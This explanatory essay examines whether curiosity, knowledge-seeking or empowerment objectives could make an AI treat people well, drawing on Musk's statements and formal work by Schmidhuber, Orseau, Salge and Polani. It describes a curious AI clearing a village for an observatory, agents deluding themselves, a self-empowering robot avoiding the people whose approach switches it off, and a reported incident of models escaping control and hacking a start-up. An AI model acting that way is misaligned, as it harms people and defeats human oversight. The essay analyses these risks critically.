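# Can Prosocial Values Emerge from a Single Objective Without Specifying Values?

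## What is being claimed, and the ideas it rests on

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act in ways that are good for people. Most of this work relies on explicit value specification, in which developers give the system a statement, reward or set of labels that marks certain outcomes or acts as morally good or bad. A smaller group of researchers and entrepreneurs think this may be unnecessary. They propose a single objective, which is one quantity for an agent to maximise, with no separate list of goods, duties or prohibitions. They expect that an agent with this objective will treat others decently.

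Suppose a designer gives an agent (a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions) a single objective: "Act so as to keep the largest number of different futures within your reach." The objective doesn't mention people. The designer then puts the agent in charge of a building where people live and work. Will the agent treat them well?

Researchers have been writing objectives of this kind, called intrinsic motivations, since the 1990s. In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) fit several of them, including seeking knowledge and maximising control over the future, into one mathematical framework. All of them depend only on the loop in which an agent acts, senses the result and acts again, and nobody has to tell the agent beforehand what anything in the world means. In these objectives, a person counts only as a part of the surroundings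 that affects what the agent can do or sense.

### Three claims

"The agent will be good to people" can mean at least three things, and arguments for one often pass as arguments for another.

The most modest claim is that, in some conditions, the agent does things that benefit others, whatever its motive. This is roughly how most animal behaviour researchers use the word "prosocial". *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* reports that most describe such acts purely by their costs and benefits, though some consider concern for the other essential.

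A stronger claim is that the agent comes to care about others' good as an end in itself. This is what the psychologist Daniel Batson means by altruism, which he defines as "motivation with the ultimate goal of increasing another's welfare" (quoted in *The effect of conversation on altruism*). An agent with prosocial values in this sense should keep helping others even when helping no longer benefits it.

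The strongest claim is that the objective alone is enough for a good outcome at any level of capability, without added rules or an overseer.

A landlord who cares only about rental income repairs boilers on the day they break, because tenants write reviews and empty flats earn nothing. Anyone who judged him on one winter's conduct would call him a good landlord. Then a factory opens nearby, flats become scarce, and he can fill any of them within the hour, so he stops answering calls about the boiler. He never cared about the tenants' comfort for itself, so the claim about motive was false all along. If he then grows rich enough to buy every flat in town, reviews can no longer hurt him, and he may earn most by evicting everybody and letting to tourists. The claim about sufficiency therefore fails too, because the aim that led him to keep tenants warm can lead him to evict them once he has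 enough power. People do show the milder part of this pattern. *Consumption replaces charity* cites findings that egoists help more in public than in private, for the sake of their reputation.

Even the claim about behaviour needs evidence, and Yoshida and Man (2025) tested it in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* with a small simulation modelled on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. Two agents each have an energy level, high or low, and at every step a high level drops to low with a probability of 0.1. Only one agent, the possessor, can act. It can eat the food, which restores its own energy, or pass it, which restores its partner's. When the possessor's reward depended only on its own energy, it rarely passed food over the course of training. Letting it see its partner's energy level made little difference. It began to share when the researchers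 added half of the partner's energy shortfall to the possessor's own, so that the partner's low energy reduced the possessor's reward. When it could also see its partner's energy level, it learned to pass food selectively, when the partner needed it.

The run ended if either agent stayed low on energy for ten steps in a row, so a starved partner ended the possessor's run too. This would have been a direct selfish reason to share if the reward had depended on the length of the run, but agents were rewarded for restoring energy, not for lasting longer. A differently worded self-regarding objective might have produced a different result. The experiment does show that information about another's need is not enough by itself to produce help, which in this world came from a term the designers had put in.

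### Three routes

If values are to emerge without such a term, something has to produce them, and advocates have three different mechanisms in mind.

An agent may treat people well because they score highly on the objective itself. Elon Musk reasons this way when he proposes a maximally curious AI that would keep humanity because humanity is interesting. Such an agent would keep people as they are only while no other use of the same matter and energy scores higher. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a critique of Musk's idea on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalls scientists who made colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, then went back to crueller experiments once they had found out.

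Helping people may also be a means to an unrelated goal. An agent whose score has nothing to do with human happiness can still gain from trade, trust and shared work. *Reducing the risk of catastrophically misaligned AI*, a forum essay, calls compassion and loyalty "convergent subgoals of social interaction", arguing that groups do not long tolerate members who lack them. The phrase adapts the idea of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals tend to have reason to use the same means. The essay concedes that this does not guarantee even human survival. Help given for a return lasts only while others can repay it or punish its absence, and an agent far stronger than everyone around it has least to gain or fear from them.

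In the remaining mechanism, pursuing the objective might change what the agent values, so that care for others that began as a by-product persists after the benefit has gone. Only this one of the three leads to prosocial values in the full sense, and it is also the hardest to steer. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character the company intends for its Claude models, states that training even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on a model's understanding of what it is. For example, a model that learns always to recommend professional help, even when this does the person no good, might generalise to being the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person's needs.

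So side effects can change an agent's values greatly without making it kind. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* adds that it is hard to know which values an agent has acquired. Reinforcement learning rewards some actions and punishes others, so it selects for behaviour, and many different aims fit the same rewarded behaviour. An AI that passes every test of curiosity might be curious only about objects that already exist, and might therefore forbid people to have children.

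Some hope that an AI could acquire prosocial values through reasoning instead of training. *Morality as Cooperation Part I*, another forum essay, suggests that if universal moral values exist, an AI might derive them by itself, without an external loss function (the error score that training reduces). The opposing view is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

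### Bits of uncertainty and bits of control

Several of the proposed objectives come from information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. The two ideas they need are entropy and mutual information.

Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about something before anyone looks. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, because one yes-or-no question settles how the coin landed. If a friend is in one of four rooms, all equally likely, finding her takes two questions ("Upstairs?" and "At the front?"), so the entropy is two bits. If she is certain to be in the kitchen, the entropy is zero. The general formula, which also covers outcomes that are not equally likely, is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each outcome. This is the average surprise, log₂(1/p), with each outcome weighted by its probability.

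Mutual information is the amount of that uncertainty that goes away when you learn something else. A lamp that is on half the time has one bit of uncertainty about its state. If the wall switch works, looking at it removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between switch and lamp is one bit. If the wire is cut, looking at the switch removes none of it, and the mutual information is zero. In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known.

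If X is an agent's action and Y is what the agent senses afterwards, their mutual information measures the agent's control, or how much its choice of action affects what it senses next. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes a measure of the same name, which is the largest value this mutual information can reach across all ways of assigning probabilities to the available actions.

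For example, an agent stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room. If it picks each door a quarter of the time, the uncertainty about which room it ends up in is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Once the door is known, no uncertainty remains, so the mutual information between door and room is 2 − 0 = 2 bits.

Then a builder joins two of the rooms into one, so the agent's four doors lead to only three rooms. If it still chooses evenly among the doors, it enters the enlarged room half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, which gives ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. If it instead uses each of the two doors to the enlarged room a sixth of the time and each of the other doors a third of the time, it enters all three rooms equally often. That gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which is the maximum.

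In any world without chance, control is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states an agent can reach. Uncertainty over n outcomes is at most log₂ n bits, and the agent reaches that maximum by choosing one course of action for each reachable state and using them equally often. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) restates this proof for sequences of actions and credits it to Salge and colleagues. Taking the maximum matters little with four doors, but it matters a great deal when most actions are duplicates. In an example from *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), a large number of actions do the same thing and one does something else. Choosing evenly among all of them gives less than a tenth of a bit, while the maximum is one bit, which correctly reflects the agent's two real choices.

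Empowerment measures what an agent could do, so an agent can have a lot of it while standing still. Salge and colleagues compare it to owning a corkscrew, which most people would rather have than not, even when they have no bottle to open. They call the measure task-independent because it doesn't include any particular goal. This also makes its moral consequences uncertain. If an injured person lies behind one of the four doors, the agent's empowerment is still two bits. Freeing the person and permanently locking the door each add to empowerment if they lead to distinguishable states. Which states count as distinguishable also depends on the agent's sensors. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this explicit with a "sensor" term, which someone has to choose and which selects the parts of the future state the agent seeks to control.

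Curiosity can be measured with a formula closely related to the one for empowerment. This measure, information gain, is how much an observation is expected to reduce an agent's uncertainty, which is the mutual information between the observation and whatever the agent does not yet know. The two objectives can still favor different actions. An agent with many options in a world it understands poorly already has high empowerment, but it would still explore if it were maximizing information gain.

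### Why leave values out?

A designer who wants an AI to treat people well could tell it to do so. People who prefer another approach have three main reasons, some of which support using a single objective more strongly than others.

One reason not to specify values is that people disagree about them. Musk objects to programming morality because one must then ask whose morality to program. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that appealing to shared values does little to help, because values that apply universally, such as justice or welfare, are too abstract to serve as working objectives. The choice may also fall to very few people. Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, which favours giving AI prosocial drives, discusses the concern that those drives would reflect the values of the company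 that trains it. *Position* (2026) holds that developers can already train an AI to share the outlook of a techno-optimist, a degrowth environmentalist or a party cadre. But it proposes more specification, with fixed minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and room for variety beyond them. Disagreement is a reason to be careful about what goes into a system, and one way to do that is to specify only a short list of values that most people can accept.

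Another reason not to specify values is that doing so is difficult. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) combines three old problems. First, records of what people choose do not reveal what they ought to choose, since the record looks the same whether a person chose from conviction, on a whim or through a misunderstanding. Second, values such as liberty and mercy may have no common measure, in which case no single numerical ranking of outcomes is correct. Third, the words used to specify values change their meaning as AI changes the world. For example, an assistant trained to obtain consent may build such rapport with its users that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. Explicit approval would then no longer mean free choice, although the training treated them as the same thing.

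A single objective might avoid at least part of this problem. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes that an AI look after people's ability to bring about whatever they might desire, so that it doesn't need to form beliefs about what they actually desire. The paper predicts that corrigibility (acceptance of correction) and respect for norms will emerge from this one aim. However, this objective mentions humans, unlike the earlier line about keeping futures within reach. Spizzirri's argument also supports single objectives less than it first appears to. He criticises optimisation toward any fixed formal object, including a reward function, and locates the danger in closure, the point at which a specification stops responding to the world it governs. His criticism therefore applies strongly to a one-line objective that nobody may revise.

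The last reason is the fear of making today's moral errors permanent. People once saw nothing wrong with slavery, and an AI built to their values might have kept it going. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* agrees with Musk that even someone who likes the values of San Francisco's professional class in 2023 should worry about making them permanent. Anthropic accepts that parts of its own document may come to look "deeply wrong in retrospect", and plans to keep revising it. Advocates of a single objective hope instead to avoid writing down any moral values that could become outdated, but someone still has to pick the objective. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* also observes that an AI that follows orders will stop when its owner sees the mistake, while Musk would lose that control over an AI whose only aim was curiosity.

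## The case for curiosity: an AI that seeks information would keep people

Elon Musk, who founded xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, accepts this loss of control because he expects people to lose control of advanced AI whatever they build. He proposes that an AI curious enough about the universe would want people in it. The researchers who defined curiosity mathematically mostly did not consider human survival, but their formulas make it possible to state his argument more exactly than he does.

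### Musk's argument

Musk announced xAI on 12 July 2023. TechCentral reported that he said that evening the company would try to build a "maximally curious" AI instead of programming morality into one, and Information Age (2023) quoted his objection about whose morality it would be. Two days later he explained how curiosity would protect people. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, quotes him as saying that to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, humanity is "much more interesting than not humanity". He doubted that the solar system's planets, moons and asteroids combined were as interesting. *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won’t save humanity*, from The News International, quotes a video in which he calls it his intuition that the most curious and most truth-seeking AI is also the safest.

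Musk gave the fullest version of this argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the entrepreneur John Collison. He started from xAI's mission, which is to understand the universe. Nothing can understand the universe unless it exists, he argued, so an AI with this aim would want intelligence to last, spread and take many forms. It would also be curious about everything, including where humanity will go. He said that Mars is "kind of boring" because it is mostly rocks, and that an AI that removed people would never see how they might have developed.

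Patel asked why the AI would not prefer something else to humans, such as whatever it could turn them into. Musk expects robots to do most of the colonising of the galaxy, but thinks that many copies of one robot add little of interest. He answered that eliminating humanity would only slightly increase the number of robots, while the AI would lose all the information associated with humanity. Scott Alexander, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this argument because people can be more interesting than rocks or extra robots without being the most interesting thing an AI could make.

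Truth-seeking has a separate role in Musk's argument, because an AI with false beliefs would only think that it understood the universe. He therefore wants to train AI against physical reality, where a badly designed rocket blows up however persuasive its designer is. He also fears that forcing an AI to say things it doesn't believe could drive it to do terrible things. Patel objected that Nazi and Soviet physicists had sought the truth about physics very successfully, and that nobody would want those scientists to keep gaining power. Musk replied that scientists stuck in a system may not believe in it. When pressed on why a truth-seeking Grok would care about human consciousness, he said, "These things are only probabilities, they're not certainties."

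His plan also doesn't follow his slogan strictly. He told Patel that he would remind Grok to expand human consciousness, which explicitly specifies a value, though very briefly. He also spoke several times of giving AI the right values.

He has become blunter about control. He told Patel that if there were a million times more silicon intelligence than biological intelligence, it would be foolish to assume that people could stay in charge. Hetzner's *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (2025) had already reported that Musk would want to be there to see it even if AI proved bad for humanity. In a July 2026 interview, he advised people to "enjoy the ride". According to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026), he recorded the interview the day before OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped human control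 during a security test and hacked a start-up.

In August 2026 SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding company Cursor, and Musk addressed the new staff by video. According to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*, he admitted that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors. He also told the audience of more than 1,000 people (Vesti.bg, *Мъск*) that AI models would inevitably become too capable for humans to control, so SpaceX should build such models before its rivals did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, asks why it would matter who builds them first if nobody can control them, and cites Grok's racist output as a reason not to trust Musk with the job.

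The February interview contains a possible answer. If control of the AI will end anyway, what happens next depends on the values it has by then, and its builder has the most influence over those. This answer makes sense only if Musk is right about what curiosity leads to. For him to be right, "interesting" would have to mean something definite, and people would have to remain interesting in that sense.

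### What an observation is worth

Information gain is the simplest candidate for that definite meaning. An agent has several hypotheses about the world and gives each a probability, which is its prior belief. After an observation it revises these probabilities with Bayes' rule to get its posterior belief. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures in bits how far the posterior has moved from the prior, and it is zero when the observation changes nothing. Since the agent has to choose what to look at before it knows what it will see, it averages the divergence over the possible results x, weighting each by its probability:

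IG = Σₓ p(x) Σₕ p(h|x) log₂ [p(h|x) / p(h)]

Here p(h) is the prior probability of hypothesis h, and p(h|x) is its posterior probability after result x.

Suppose an agent wants to know whether a river or the rain fills a village well. It thinks the two are equally likely, and it has a chemical test that gives the right answer 90% of the time. If the test points to the river, the agent's belief in the river rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and its belief in the rain falls to 0.1. The divergence of its new beliefs from its old ones is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits. A result pointing to the rain would move its beliefs equally far the other way, so the first test yields 0.53 bits on average.

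The agent expects to learn much less from a second test. It now assigns a probability of 0.82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) to the second result agreeing with the first. Agreement would raise its belief in the river only from 0.9 to about 0.99, a movement of 0.10 bits. Disagreement would return it to even odds, a movement of 0.74 bits, but the chance of that is only 0.18. The average is 0.82 × 0.10 + 0.18 × 0.74, or about 0.21 bits. For a third test, the average would be about 0.12 bits.

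If there is a second well nearby that the agent has never examined, a first test there is worth 0.53 bits, so the agent moves to the second well after testing the first one once. At that point, it still has a one in ten chance of being wrong about the first well. Repeated tests of one well can provide at most one bit in total, because that was all the uncertainty at the start.

To hold an information-seeking agent's interest for long, something must keep giving it new things to learn. The agent's hypotheses determine what counts as new, and someone has to supply those hypotheses or a rule for generating them. For example, an agent whose hypotheses are all about wells will learn only what villagers know about wells.

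### Compression progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, has developed artificial curiosity since 1990 and bases it on data compression. An agent that finds a regularity in its records can store them in fewer bits. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008), the agent stores everything it has sensed and done, and keeps improving a program that compresses this history. Whenever the program improves, the agent receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved, and it learns to choose the actions it expects to bring the most reward.

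Suppose an agent watches a lamp for 1,000 seconds and stores one bit for each second, on or off. It then notices that the lamp changes every second, so it replaces all 1,000 bits with the rule "start with on, then alternate". The rule might take 30 bits to write down, in which case the agent earns 970 bits of reward. It earns this only once, and watching the lamp any longer adds no reward. If the lamp had flickered at random, the record would have stayed at 1,000 bits and the agent would have earned nothing.

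Schmidhuber calls something beautiful to an observer if the observer can describe it briefly, and interesting if the observer is learning to describe it more briefly. He defines interestingness as the first derivative of beauty, or the steepness of the learning curve. A dark room is boring because the agent can already predict it perfectly, and white noise is boring because the agent will never be able to predict it. His first version of this idea, from 1990, rewarded prediction errors, which are largest for noise. In 1991 he changed the reward to improvements in prediction, and a 1995 version rewarded information gain, the divergence between prior and posterior.

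Information gain assumes an agent that draws every valid conclusion from what it sees, while Schmidhuber's compression progress assumes an observer with limited computing power. He expects this observer to lose interest in anything it can't learn to compress, or can learn only with too much computation. People would therefore hold its attention only while it could still learn to compress human affairs further. A weak learner might be unable to tell them from noise, and a strong enough one might find them so predictable that it had nothing left to learn.

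Schmidhuber presents the drive mainly as an aid to agents that have other goals and are seldom rewarded for them, not as a source of morality. His paper does claim that a great deal follows from one simple principle. Its title lists eleven examples, including beauty, creativity, music and jokes, but not concern for others.

### Agents that seek only knowledge

Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* starts with AIXI, a theoretical ideal of an agent that maximises reward in an unknown world, and removes the reward. The resulting agent needs no teacher and aims only to explore its world completely. Its hypotheses include every world that a computer program could generate, and simpler worlds start with higher probabilities. In the version that Leike and Hutter analyse in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), each extra bit in the shortest program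 for a world halves that world's starting probability.

Orseau's early agent looked for observations with high entropy, which are the ones it could least predict. This works in a world without chance, where each hypothesis predicts one definite observation. All the agent's uncertainty about what it will see then comes from not knowing which world it is in, so entropy and information gain are equal, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. When chance is involved, the two can differ. The result of the first well test has one bit of entropy, but 0.47 bits come from the unreliability of the test and only 0.53 concern the well. A fair coin flip also has one bit of entropy but gives no information about anything else, so an agent that seeks entropy can keep flipping coins forever.

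*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) corrected this by having the agent maximise expected information gain. The paper shows that this agent doesn't mistake noise for information, avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. The last result partly answers the fear that a curious AI would try every experiment once, including the terrible ones, because the agent can learn what a fire would do to a library without lighting one. However, being able to infer an act's consequences gives an agent no reason to avoid the act when it has something else to gain from it.

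Knowledge-seeking agents also resist one kind of self-deception. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau considered what four kinds of agent would do with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own inputs. A reward-seeking agent can use the box to show itself a high reward forever. The box undermined the aims of every agent except the knowledge-seeker, because data that an agent has written itself gives it no information about the world. This is the best formal support for Musk's belief that curiosity and truth-seeking go together.

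These results all concern ideal agents, and Orseau and colleagues ran their experiments in toy worlds. The agents' prediction method is incomputable, meaning that no program can carry it out exactly. Leike and Hutter prove that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, a program can still approach a nearly optimal policy through successive guesses, though it cannot determine whether it has run long enough. Exploration can also harm the explorer. Schmidhuber acknowledges that his approach ignores the possibility that curiosity may "kill the cat". *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes an agent with a weaker guarantee, that it will eventually perform about as well as a mentor. This approach to safe exploration therefore relies on a teacher, which Orseau's agent did not have.

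### Curiosity with preferences attached

Active inference, a theory of the brain that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, has a curiosity term too. An agent of this kind scores each possible course of action by its expected free energy, G, and prefers the lowest score. In its usual form,

G = −(expected information gain) − E[log₂ p(o)]

The first term makes an agent curious. In the second term, E is the average over the observations o that the agent expects, and p(o) is a probability distribution that is high for observations the agent is meant to prefer. It can seem as though nobody specified these preferences, because they are written as beliefs and the agent receives no outside reward signal.

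Suppose the agent looks after a tenant in a cottage near the well on a cold night. It has time either to test the well, which would give it 0.53 bits of information, or to light the stove, which is certain to warm the room but would teach it nothing. Its designer has set the preferred probability of a warm room at 0.9 and of a cold one at 0.1. A cold room therefore adds log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits, to an action's score, and a warm one adds 0.15. Testing the well scores 3.32 − 0.53 = 2.79 and lighting the stove scores 0.15. The agent chooses the action with the lower score, so it lights the stove. If the designer had set both probabilities at 0.5, either room would add one bit. Testing the well would then score 0.47 and lighting the stove 1, so the agent would test the well and leave the tenant in the cold.

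The designer chose the two numbers that keep the tenant warm. Expected free energy is a single quantity, but it specifies values explicitly whenever p(o) favours what is good for people. When p(o) favours nothing, it reduces to information gain. Biehl and colleagues find that the same machinery for inference and action also works with knowledge-seeking or empowerment as the objective, although some of Friston's writings suggest that expected free energy follows from the theory itself. So a designer who uses active inference still has to choose an objective and, if it is expected free energy, the preferences as well.

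### Why a curious agent would keep people

Without preferences, the argument for keeping people has to rest on what they contribute to knowledge. The question about the well was fixed, so an agent could finish answering it. A lifeless planet raises an enormous number of questions, but most of them stay the same while the agent works through them. People keep adding to what there is to know as they invent machines, change their languages, quarrel and raise children who disagree with them. A coin also produces something new with every flip, but studying it doesn't help to predict the next one. Much of what people do has causes and patterns that an observer can learn, and both Schmidhuber's agent and the knowledge-seekers look for this kind of novelty. People also run experiments and ask questions of their own, some of which might not have occurred to the AI.

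The same reasoning gives the agent a motive to leave people some freedom. If it dictated everything they did, it would already know what they would do and would learn little by watching them, much like an agent with a delusion box reading messages it had written to itself. An advocate can therefore hope that curiosity would do more than keep people alive in captivity.

The case is stronger because destroying people is irreversible, whereas an agent that keeps them can still get rid of them later. This asymmetry gives waiting a value of its own when a decision-maker is uncertain and expects to learn more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher named this quasi-option value in their work on the development of natural areas.

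Suppose a curious AI controls a valley with a village in it and could clear the valley to build an observatory. The observatory would give it 100 bits of information if it starts building now and 90 if it starts in a year. The AI doesn't know how much the villagers would teach it in the long run, but it thinks 160 bits and 20 bits are equally likely, an average of 90. If it had to decide based on what it knows today, it would clear the village, because it expects 100 bits from building now and 90 from the villagers.

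Suppose that a year of observation would show which figure is right. The AI can wait, then keep the village if the answer is 160 and otherwise build the observatory late for 90. Waiting is then worth ½ × 160 + ½ × 90 = 125 bits, more than the 100 from clearing the village at once. The chance to find out first adds 35 bits to the value of keeping the village (125 − 90), and this is its quasi-option value. The AI spares the villagers even though it currently estimates that they are worth less than the observatory.

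This is the strongest form of the argument, because the AI only needs to be unsure whether people are the most interesting use of the valley, expect to find out later, and lose little by waiting. The proof by Orseau and colleagues about traps is close to a formal version of it. But they define a trap as something the agent itself cannot escape, whereas an AI that destroyed humanity could still learn from the rest of the universe. It would count the loss of people as one loss among others, though possibly a very large one.

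The argument also protects people only while the AI has something left to learn about their value. In the example, the AI clears the village after a year in half of all cases. A real AI might take far longer to judge humanity's value, and people who kept changing might keep it uncertain. But each test of the well left the agent with less to gain from the next, which suggests that the AI's reason to keep people could shrink as it studies them. How long people would be safe depends on whether they can produce surprises faster than an increasingly intelligent AI learns to predict them.

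## The case for empowerment: an AI that maximises people's options would help them

An AI that keeps people only for what it can learn from them has no reason to make their lives easier. Advocates of empowerment instead want an AI to increase what people are able to do. If it gives people more options, removes obstacles and keeps them from getting trapped, they can use the extra freedom however they like, and the AI doesn't need to know what they want to do with it.

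### Control as a channel

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 and defined it as a channel capacity. In Claude Shannon's theory of communication, channel capacity is the most information that a line, such as a telephone wire, can carry from a sender to a receiver. In empowerment, the sender is an agent choosing its actions, the line is the world, and the receiver is the same agent a few moments later.

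For an agent that looks n steps ahead, the formula is

E(r) = maxₚ I(Aₜ, Aₜ₊₁, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁ ; Sₜ₊ₙ | r)

E(r) is the agent's empowerment, in bits, when the world is in state r. The present moment is t, and n is the horizon, the number of steps the calculation looks ahead. Each A is the action at one step, and Sₜ₊ₙ is the agent's sensor reading after the last step. I is the mutual information between the actions and that reading, given the state r, and maxₚ means the largest value of I over all possible probabilities p of the action sequences. The formula includes r because empowerment can guide an agent's choices only if the agent works out a separate value for each state, as *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) explains.

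The agent typically estimates the empowerment of each state it could reach next and moves to the state with the most. It doesn't act on the probabilities in p, and like the owner of the corkscrew it may value an option that it never uses. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) describes an agent that prefers to stand where it could jump off a cliff, but keeps a little further from the edge if it might slip.

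### Opening a door

In a simple example, a wall runs down the middle of a grid two squares high and four squares wide, dividing it into two rooms of four squares each. The lower half of the wall has a locked door that only a robot can open. A woman stands on the square just left of the door. At each step she can move one square up, down, left or right, or stay where she is, and she can always tell which square she is on. Nothing in this world happens by chance, so her empowerment is the logarithm of the number of squares she can reach.

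| Horizon | Door locked | Door open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 3 squares, 1.58 bits | 4 squares, 2 bits |
| 2 steps | 4 squares, 2 bits | 7 squares, 2.81 bits |
| 3 steps | 4 squares, 2 bits | 8 squares, 3 bits |

With a horizon of three steps, opening the door raises her empowerment from 2 bits to 3. A robot that maximises her empowerment will therefore open it, whether she wants to fetch a book from the other room or has no plans.

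Unreliable options add less empowerment. If her only choice is whether to stay or go through the door, a door that always opens gives her one bit. If it jams half the time, then under the best p she tries it 40% of the time and gets through 20% of the time. The uncertainty about where she ends up is then 0.72 bits, of which 0.40 come from the jamming and only 0.32 from her own choice. Repairing the door would add 0.68 bits, so the robot has a reason to do that too.

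The robot also gains nothing by opening doors at random. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot in charge of four doors, one of which is too small for the person, while two others lead to the same place. Opening the fourth door and either of those two gives the person as many options as opening all four. In the same example, a robot that tries to guess which door the person wants opens the wrong one.

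### Whose options the agent counts

In these examples the actions and sensors in the formula belong to the woman, but the robot does the maximising. If the formula used the robot's own actions and sensors, the robot would look after itself instead. It might still open the door to give itself more room to move, but it would not take her freedom into account.

Salge and Polani simulated a self-empowering robot with a safety device that switches it off whenever a person comes close. The robot can do nothing while it is off, so its empowerment near a person is zero and it avoids people. They also describe a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game that avoided standing in the human player's line of fire. Its designers reduced this avoidance by having it assume that the player would never choose to kill it.

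The woman's options are harder to count when the robot reacts to her, because what she can achieve then depends on what the robot will do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) therefore defines a person's empowerment relative to the robot's policy and lets the person adjust each move to what has happened so far.

### A substitute for Asimov's laws

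Salge and Polani combine both kinds of empowerment with a third to serve some of the purposes of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. In Asimov's 1942 story, a robot must not injure people or let them come to harm, must obey them unless this conflicts with the first law, and must protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two. Robots cannot reliably apply these laws because even human lawyers argue about what "harm" means. Salge and Polani wanted quantities that a robot could calculate without understanding language.

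| Law | What the robot maximises | Whose actions | Whose sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: protect people | Human empowerment | The person's | The person's |
| Second: obey people | Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's | The robot's |
| Third: protect itself | Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's |

In the simulation for the first law, a laser beam blocked a person's way. The beam could not hurt the robot, and the person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in front of the beam. The robot had a reason to do this only when the person was close enough to go past. Death needs no special penalty because a dead person can do nothing and so has zero empowerment. But an injury that hurts a person without limiting what she can do does not reduce her empowerment.

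Transfer empowerment, the substitute for the second law, measures how much a person's actions can affect what the robot senses. If a person has four gestures and the robot goes to a different corner of the room for each, the transfer empowerment is two bits. If the robot ignores her, it is zero. However, a robot that went to the corner opposite the one she pointed at would also score two bits. Salge and Polani acknowledge that only the consistency of the response matters. They expect people to learn what each gesture does and use it as a command, so that they can control the robot even though it doesn't understand orders.

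The three quantities can conflict. When a person gains full control over where the robot goes, the robot loses that control, so raising the second quantity can lower the third. Ranking them strictly, as Asimov did, doesn't work well, because some tiny gain in human empowerment is nearly always available and the robot would never get to the other two. In the dungeon game, the designers used a weighted sum of the different kinds of empowerment. When enemies threatened both the player and the companion, the companion first saved itself while the player took minor damage, then killed the enemies. A player might well want this, since a dead companion can't help later.

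Salge and Polani suspect that human empowerment might be enough by itself if the robot looked years ahead, because it would then keep itself in working order and respond to people, both of which increase what people can do. This dependence on a long horizon is also the proposal's greatest weakness. Environmental laws restrict what people may do now to prevent damage later, and a robot with a short horizon would take account only of the restriction. Salge and Polani do not claim a complete account of ethical behaviour, and they treat safety and compliance as secondary to whatever job the robot has.

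### Why one aim might serve everyone

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, goes much further, arguing that a safe AI does not need a detailed model of human values because helping people gain power over their own futures is enough.

He begins with instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would tend to seek power for itself because power helps achieve most goals. Most writers on AI safety treat this as a danger, but it also implies that power is useful to almost any person. Suppose one person wants to raise a family, another to sail round the world and a third to prove a theorem. Health, money, knowledge and a longer life would help all three, so an AI that gave them these things could help without learning what each of them wanted.

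Cannell thinks evolution used the same shortcut. Reproduction is decades away for a newborn, much too far ahead for its brain to plan for. Evolution therefore gave people drives with earlier rewards, such as curiosity and a desire for status, and he sees most of these drives as approximations of empowerment. He makes exceptions for sexual attraction, and for love and empathy towards family and allies. If he is right, an AI that maximised people's empowerment would serve much of what they value without anybody having to list those values.

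He then argues that at least one of four statements must be true:

- In realistic worlds, most goals don't lead agents to seek empowerment.
- Approximations of empowerment are of no use to an advanced AI.
- An advanced AI will not learn models of itself and of others.
- An altruistic AI differs from a selfish one only in whose empowerment it maximises.

He finds the first three hard to believe, which leaves the fourth. An AI that could predict and increase its own power would have most of what it needed to increase someone else's. Anyone who says human empowerment is impossible to calculate would also have to explain how a selfish AI could calculate its own. He regards the altruistic version as a form of the golden rule, because the AI does for people what it would want done for itself in their position.

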